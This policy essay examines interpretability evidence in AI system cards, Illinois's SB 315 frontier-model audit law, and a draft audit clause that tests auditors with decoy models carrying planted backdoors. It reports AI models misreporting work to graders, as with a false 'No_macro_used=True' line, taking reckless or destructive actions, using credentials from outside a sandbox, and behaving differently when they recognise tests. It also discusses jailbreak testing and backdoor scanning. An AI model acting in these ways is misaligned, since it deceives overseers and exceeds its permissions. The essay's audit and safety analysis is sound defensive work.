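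The 5 per cent line is based on a control group of 50 real coding conversations, of which 2 were positive. With so few conversations, the true rate in ordinary coding work could be as high as 12 per cent. Counting a conversation as positive if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test also magnifies errors. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5 per cent of conversations would be wrongly positive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. It moved in the expected direction when they steered the model towards or away from suspecting a test, and it fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic.

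Such descriptions can add to a transcript by suggesting why a model did something. In one case from Claude Mythos Preview's training, the model had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and included the line "No_macro_used=True". A careful reader of the script could have caught the false statement, but the descriptions also suggested that the model had added it to mislead whoever graded the work.

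### The effect on later release decisions

Anthropic has since expanded its use of these methods. The contents list of its card for what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5 includes a second round of steering to suppress the model's recognition of tests, and the use of autoencoder features to investigate deception by omission. According to the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored activations on a large scale during the model's reinforcement learning.

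The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that Anthropic's internal analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic still released the model. The card for Claude Sonnet 5, from the same month, reports that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour and treated this as a trend to watch.

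In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 because of a series of real-world incidents it had disclosed. Earlier internal findings had apparently not changed the rating.

System cards don't fully show how much interpretability evidence matters, because they describe models that a company decided to release. If interpretability had led Anthropic to retrain or abandon a model, the public might never hear of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), complains that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds still depend on overall impressions. An outsider can't work out from a card what interpretability result would have delayed a release.

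The latest card raises the same difficulty as the Sonnet 4.5 card. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The improvement could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. Repeating the 2025 steering experiment on these scenarios would help distinguish these explanations.

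### Forecasts and the position in December 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that recent breakthroughs had put interpretability research on the right track, with "a real chance of success", but warned that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to understand it. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic aims to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

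That target now looks ambitious. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, reports that Anthropic's team has largely moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors it runs in production, though the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

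Lindsey also explains that the work has become more urgent because, as models write down less of their reasoning, reading it will catch fewer problems. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including attacks by its models on real computer systems.

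Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. The team had already published negative results on sparse autoencoders, which Neel Nanda discussed in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Simple linear probes detected harmful prompts better than more sophisticated methods, and were 99.9 per cent accurate even when a jailbreak had got past the model's refusals. They are also cheap enough to run on every query, whereas monitoring with another language model might cost 100 times as much.

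As with backdoor scanners, most alarms would still be false if harmful queries were rare. If one query in 10,000 is harmful and the probe is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, only about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct. The probe is excellent for choosing which queries to examine more closely, but too many of its alarms would be false to justify closing a customer's account automatically.

OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research have studied test recognition by editing a model's written reasoning. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) reports that the model took covert actions more often when they removed remarks about being tested, and less often when they added such remarks. This agrees with Anthropic's steering results, which were obtained by a different method, so those results are less likely to have come from a quirk of one company's models or tools.

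Complete explanation still has supporters. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, have one main function. Older work had suggested that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), considers this an important advance but warns that some of the excitement was excessive, partly because the old and new percentages are not directly comparable. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) takes the possibility of a breakthrough seriously but describes the field as very far from a solution. Even if an auditor knew what most neurons in the bank's assistant do, they would still have to work out how those neurons combine to produce a loan refusal.

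### Three forms of a legal duty

No developer could currently comply with a law requiring it to explain fully how its model works, and a regulator would have trouble recognising a false explanation. Such a law would favour whoever submitted the most convincing account, and natural language autoencoders can produce convincing text about any activation. Articles 13 and 86 of the EU's AI Act avoid this problem because the explanations they require do not concern internal mechanisms.

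The law could instead specify a set of internal measurements, such as the strength of features related to test recognition on 1,000 standard scenarios. This would be easier to enforce, but the result would depend on technical choices that a statute can't sensibly fix. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to look for the hidden objective in the 2025 auditing game, its output mentioned the objective if they read activations from just before the middle of the model, but not from two thirds of the way through. The tools also change quickly. A statute that named the Jacobian lens, a method Anthropic introduced only recently for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers, would already be out of date, because Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*.

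A fixed measurement also becomes a target for developers. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's new approach, objects that the team has no way to notice when a measurement stops tracking safety. If a law set a maximum for internal signs of test recognition, a developer could train the model until those signs disappeared. The model might still recognise tests in a way that the measurement missed, and the regulator would have lost a useful warning.

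The third option is to require evidence that an internal finding predicts behaviour. The developer would choose the method but would have to state in advance which internal signal it expects with which behaviour. It would then test the prediction on new scenarios, compare the signal with random directions and with a simpler method such as reading the transcript, and report the errors.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 test conversations, of which 20 contain a leak of account data. Its probe flags 100 conversations, including 12 of the leaks. A random selection of 100 would contain 2 on average, so the probe is clearly better than chance. But it misses 8 leaks, so a clean result should not count as proof that a conversation is safe. A regulator could understand these figures without knowing how the probe works, and compare them with those for whatever method replaces it.

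The Sonnet 4.5 study would have done fairly well under such a rule. It used random controls, tested several sets of scenarios and reported that the features predicted natural behaviour only weakly. A bank could attempt a similar study, since Anthropic has released its training code and ready-made natural language autoencoders for popular open-weight models.

There is a good case for acting before the methods mature. Behavioural tests become less informative as models get better at recognising them, and internal evidence has shown that one perfect score was partly a product of the test. A complete explanation could take indefinitely long. Anthropic has recommended white-box audits since 2025, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties they license. Anthropic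 would find such rules easier to follow than most competitors would, because it is a large developer with its own interpretability team, but that doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

The main objection is that even a flexible duty would push developers to produce findings that look good. A company could test 50 internal signals, report the one that happened to predict behaviour and leave out the rest. Requiring it to register its predictions beforehand would reduce this problem, though a regulator would need access to the records to enforce the rule. Smaller developers might also spend money on internal analysis when realistic behavioural tests would achieve more.

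These objections are strong reasons not to make a model's release depend on an internal measurement, but they are much weaker against requiring the developer to disclose which internal tests it ran, what it predicted and how often it was wrong. The developer should be free to report that its methods found nothing useful, because penalising that answer would encourage it to invent findings.

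## The Illinois audit law: what an outside auditor could certify

From January 2028, an Illinois law usually called SB 315 will require large AI developers to pay an outside auditor to check their safety work every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. California and New York had already regulated the same developers, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits. The auditor must find out whether a developer obeyed the law and followed its own published safety plan. The law does not expressly require the auditor to test a model.

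### Whom the law covers and what the auditor examines

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer that trained a dangerously capable model with fewer operations would be exempt.

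The act is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Hijacking a bank's AI assistant to steal one customer's details falls far below this threshold.

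Each covered developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, third-party assessments, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

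If a developer promises in its framework to red-team for two weeks before each release, the auditor would check that it did so and that the people who approved the release had seen the results. The auditor would not have to attempt any jailbreaks. If the framework contains no promises about backdoors, the auditor has nothing to check on that subject.

One provision in the audited part of the act might still lead an auditor to test a model. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer announced that its safeguards stop users from getting help with biological weapons, a sceptical auditor might want to test those safeguards. But the act doesn't settle whether a compliance audit includes such testing, and a cautious auditor could accept the developer's own test records as evidence of good faith.

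The audit is also annual and not tied to releases, so a developer could release a model in February and replace it before the auditor arrives.

### Access, independence and publication

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The access provision does not mention weights, activations or training data. Whether an auditor needs them depends largely on what the developer promises in its framework, so a developer that promises little can justify limiting access.

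The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. Illinois also doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, though they note that other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees.

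The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, so a reader can usually tell whether anyone tested the model. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why. State officials can also request the report, but the act allows the same redactions in their copy.

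The Illinois General Assembly set the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. A developer is liable if it skips the audit or violates its own framework, but an unfavorable audit does not block a release.

### Compliance with a vague promise

An audit of this kind can be only as demanding as the developer's framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard for an auditor to find that they broke a commitment. Most also scored close to zero on looking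 for previously unknown risks.

The benchmark was deliberately strict, and it scored written commitments, so some developers may do more than they promise. But a developer that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the immaturity of the field can't fully explain the low scores.

The Illinois law penalises developers for breaking a framework but hardly penalises them for writing a weak one, which gives their lawyers a reason to delete specific promises. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This requirement may embarrass some companies into keeping their commitments, though Stelling and colleagues found that some had already weakened theirs without clearly explaining why.

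Under the same rule, if a developer puts a precise testing commitment in its framework, an outside auditor has to check it every year, and the Attorney General can penalise the developer for ignoring it.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists what such laws commonly require: transparency reports, model cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports. The developer produces all of these itself. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to The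 Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois act does not mention adversarial testing, backdoors or interpretability, and Cooley does not list any of them among the duties in California and New York. The closest Illinois provision to adversarial testing requires a framework to cover how third parties assess the effectiveness of safeguards. The closest to backdoors concerns protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, which does not cover poisoned training data.

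Hidden objectives come up in the law only in its definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring. The definition excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, so the developer would not have to report deception as an incident if an auditor provoked it in such a test.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar logic behind SB 53, under which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies can verify their claims, but concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation system. A rule that named a particular scanner would become outdated, but that objection is much weaker against a rule requiring auditors to measure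 and publish their own error rates, because it would apply equally to next year's scanner.

### Assurance levels and the October 2026 requirements

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). That month, he and colleagues proposed a four-step scale for how much confidence an audit justifies, though the costs are rough guesses.

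| Level | Duration | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Anything the company conceals | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Problems in systems they did not sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
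| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small secret runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, in the near term, the second level for the most advanced. The Illinois law does not specify a level. An auditor could spend months interviewing staff and checking records, and reach a well-supported conclusion about how the company is run without learning anything about its models' weights.

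An auditor needs the weights and the training data to search for backdoors or hidden objectives, and gets full access to both only at the third level. But that level also involves monitoring a whole company for years. Giving an auditor the same access to one model for a few weeks is much less ambitious.

Owotogbe and colleagues published 44 requirements for robustness audits in October 2026. Under these requirements, the auditor should list what the audit excludes, record each tool's version and settings, and state how limited access weakens the conclusion. An explanation of a model's behaviour should not count as proof of what caused a failure. The last requirement covers models, data and services from outside suppliers, and was added after two survey respondents noticed it was missing.

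About 81 per cent of the ratings in their survey supported the other 43 requirements. This support is weaker than the figure suggests, because about 40 per cent of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and only a third had served as auditors or assessors in such work. Nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit. They make a good checklist for drafting, but none of them requires measuring how often an auditor finds a known flaw.

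### A draft clause for one model

Suppose the bank replaces its downloaded model with one that a large frontier developer runs on its own servers. The developer could adopt the following clause in its framework, or the bank could demand it in the contract. The certificate would cover only the model whose weights match a recorded hash, used with the filters, instructions and tools named in an attached list. The numbers in the clause are illustrative.

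1. Adversarial testing
   - Claim: experts need at least 20 hours on average to find a jailbreak that works on most of 50 listed harmful requests.
   - Access: the finished product, the model without its filters, and a description of the safeguards.
   - Method: three experts attack the model separately for 20 hours each and adapt their attacks as they go.
   - Report: the time to each success, the experts' experience and the kinds of attack they tried.
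   - Failure: the developer withholds the model until it has fixed the weakness and passed a repeat test by different experts. The auditor publishes both results.
2. Backdoor testing
   - Claim: a search with published error rates found no backdoor of the listed kinds.
   - Access: the weights and activations on the developer's machines, earlier checkpoints, a search function for the training data, and a log of who changed the weights.
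   - Method: the auditor fixes the scanners' settings in advance, runs them, compares checkpoints, searches the data and examines every flag by hand.
   - Report: the detection and false-positive rates for each kind of backdoor, every flag and its explanation, and the tests that the auditor did not run.
   - Failure: if the auditor reproduces a harmful trigger, the developer withholds the model and retrains it from a checkpoint that predates the tampering. If a flag remains unexplained, the bank keeps the model away from payments.
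3. Interpretability testing
   - Claim: internal signals that the developer names in advance predict specified misconduct better than the transcript alone does.
   - Access: everything in paragraph 2, control over the raw text that enters the model, and records of all the developer's internal tests.
   - Method: the auditor checks the predictions on 1,000 new scenarios and against random directions, then spends 100 hours looking for hidden objectives.
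   - Report: correct predictions, misses and false alarms, including a finding that the signals did not help.
   - Failure: the developer discloses a failed prediction but may release the model. If the auditor reproduces harmful behaviour, the consequences in paragraph 2 apply.

The test requires 60 hours of attacks because the developer claims that the system takes an average of 20 hours to break. If an attacker is equally likely to succeed in any hour, and success takes τ hours on average, the chance of no success in 60 hours is e^(−60/τ). For τ = 20 this is about 5 per cent, so a pass supports the claim at 95 per cent confidence. A system that took 7 hours to break, like the better one in UK AISI's published comparison, would almost never pass. The developer could claim a lower average and commission a shorter test, which would still need to be three times as long as the claimed average.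 The bank would then decide whether the lower figure was enough.

Even a developer whose claim is true can fail the test. A system with an average of 200 hours would fail about a quarter of the time, so the clause allows a repeat. It requires disclosure of both results because a developer that could hide its failures would eventually pass by luck.

The backdoor claim describes the auditor's search because no known test can establish that an arbitrary model has no backdoor. For kinds of backdoor that the auditor cannot detect, the certificate would give a detection rate of about zero, which is useful for the bank to know. The interpretability paragraph has no pass mark because developers could train their models to meet it.

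### When to test again

An annual audit is too slow for a product that changes every few weeks. Owotogbe and colleagues call for reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, but Brundage and colleagues note that nobody agrees on how large a change should require a new audit. The clause can partly avoid this question by linking each test to the part of the product that changed.

| Change | What the auditor repeats |
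|---|---|
| Further training or direct edits to the weights | All three tests, with the backdoor search focused on the new data and the changes to the weights |
| A quantized copy | The backdoor scan and a shorter attack test |
| New filters, instructions or tools | The attack test |
| A newly published attack or kind of backdoor | A test for it within 30 days |
| None for a year | All three tests |

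The certificate would lapse until the auditor had finished the relevant tests. Urgent fixes to filters need an exception. They should go live at once and be tested afterward, because otherwise a known weakness would stay open until the auditor finished.

The bank cannot check the hash because it sees only the model's outputs. The auditor could instead query the public product from time to time and compare its answers statistically with those of the audited copy.

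### Testing the auditor with planted backdoors

Illinois requires a competent auditor but has no way to measure competence. A regulator could measure it by secretly giving auditors altered copies of the model. Before an audit, a laboratory working for the regulator would fine-tune a copy on harmless data and toss a coin to decide whether to plant a backdoor in it. The auditor would examine this decoy as if it were the real model and file a report before seeing the real one, because an auditor who had both could find the altered weights by comparing them. The laboratory would also have to alter the logs and training data to match, or the auditor could use them to identify the decoy.

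An auditor who detects all of *n* planted backdoors has a true detection rate of at least 0.05^(1/n), at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a detection rate of at least 90 per cent therefore requires detecting all 29 backdoors in a test of 29. Showing a false-positive rate of no more than 10 per cent requires testing another 29 clean models without a false alarm. Testing all 58 models is feasible for an automatic scanner but not for a human team at $1 million per audit.

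The regulator could instead give each team one decoy per audit. A team that finds half the planted backdoors has a 50 per cent chance of catching the first decoy, but only a 3 per cent chance of catching five in a row. Repeated audits would eventually expose weak teams, though this might take several years. The regulator could pool results across teams to learn sooner how the profession as a whole performs.

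The laboratory should plant several kinds of backdoor, including some triggered by fixed phrases, some triggered by topics, some made by editing the weights directly, and some that become active only after fine-tuning. The auditor's certificate would then give a separate detection rate for each kind, but the rates would not cover kinds the laboratory hadn't thought of. The planted behaviour should be harmless, such as a call to a dummy function, in case a copy of the model gets out.

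Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms. They suggest, among other things, having a second auditor repeat an audit. This would reveal carelessness, but two auditors with the same blind spot would reach the same wrong answer. A decoy has a known answer, so it can reveal an error that both auditors make, and the oversight body should use both checks.

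### Objections to mandatory audits

Some critics fear that certificates will give false assurance, because a bank's board may see the words "independently audited" and ask no more questions. The usual reply is that certificates should state their scope, method and level of assurance, but this helps mainly the people who read them carefully. The draft clause also limits what the bank may do with a model that has an unexplained flag, which protects customers even if the board doesn't read the certificate. The objection is more serious for the Illinois audits, since the public could easily mistake a compliance report for a test of the model.

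Developers may also tune their models to the test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose engine software recognised emissions tests. Auditors can keep their test questions private, run them where the developer cannot watch, and add distinctive "canary" text that would later reveal whether a model had been trained on them. These precautions do not stop a model from recognising a test on its own, which is one reason to include internal measurements in the clause.

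Industry groups remain divided over the audit requirement, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. Cost is a weak objection for the companies the requirement covers. By AVERI's estimates, a $600,000 audit would cost a covered developer at most 0.12 per cent of its annual revenue, and a $5 million audit at most 1 per cent.

The shortage of experts is a better argument. Many of them own shares in the developers they would have to audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares but let other specialists who disclose theirs work in limited roles. They would also train academic researchers to enlarge the pool. The 18 months between the signing of the Illinois law and the first audit duties give the profession some time to grow, but probably not enough for every audit to include a deep search for backdoors.

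Developers worry that audits will expose their model weights. Under the clause, the auditor never receives a copy of the weights, and Illinois already allows auditors to work on the developer's premises. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, though only on small systems outside production. Security rules can also obstruct an audit, since an auditor who is not allowed to take notes will struggle to document a finding. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

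Open-weight models are the hardest case, because anyone can modify them after the audit. The auditor should test such a model before the developer publishes the weights, including with fine-tuning attacks that remove its refusals. The bank can then use the published hash to confirm that it downloaded the audited file. If the bank fine-tunes the model, the certificate no longer applies, and the bank has to repeat at least the cheaper tests itself.

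The Illinois act is unclear about who is responsible for a modified model. Its computing threshold counts both the original training and later fine-tuning, so a large bank that fine-tuned a big enough model might count as a frontier developer and need its own annual audit. The more natural reading is that the bank must have used enough computing power itself to meet the threshold, which would leave the modified model without an auditor.
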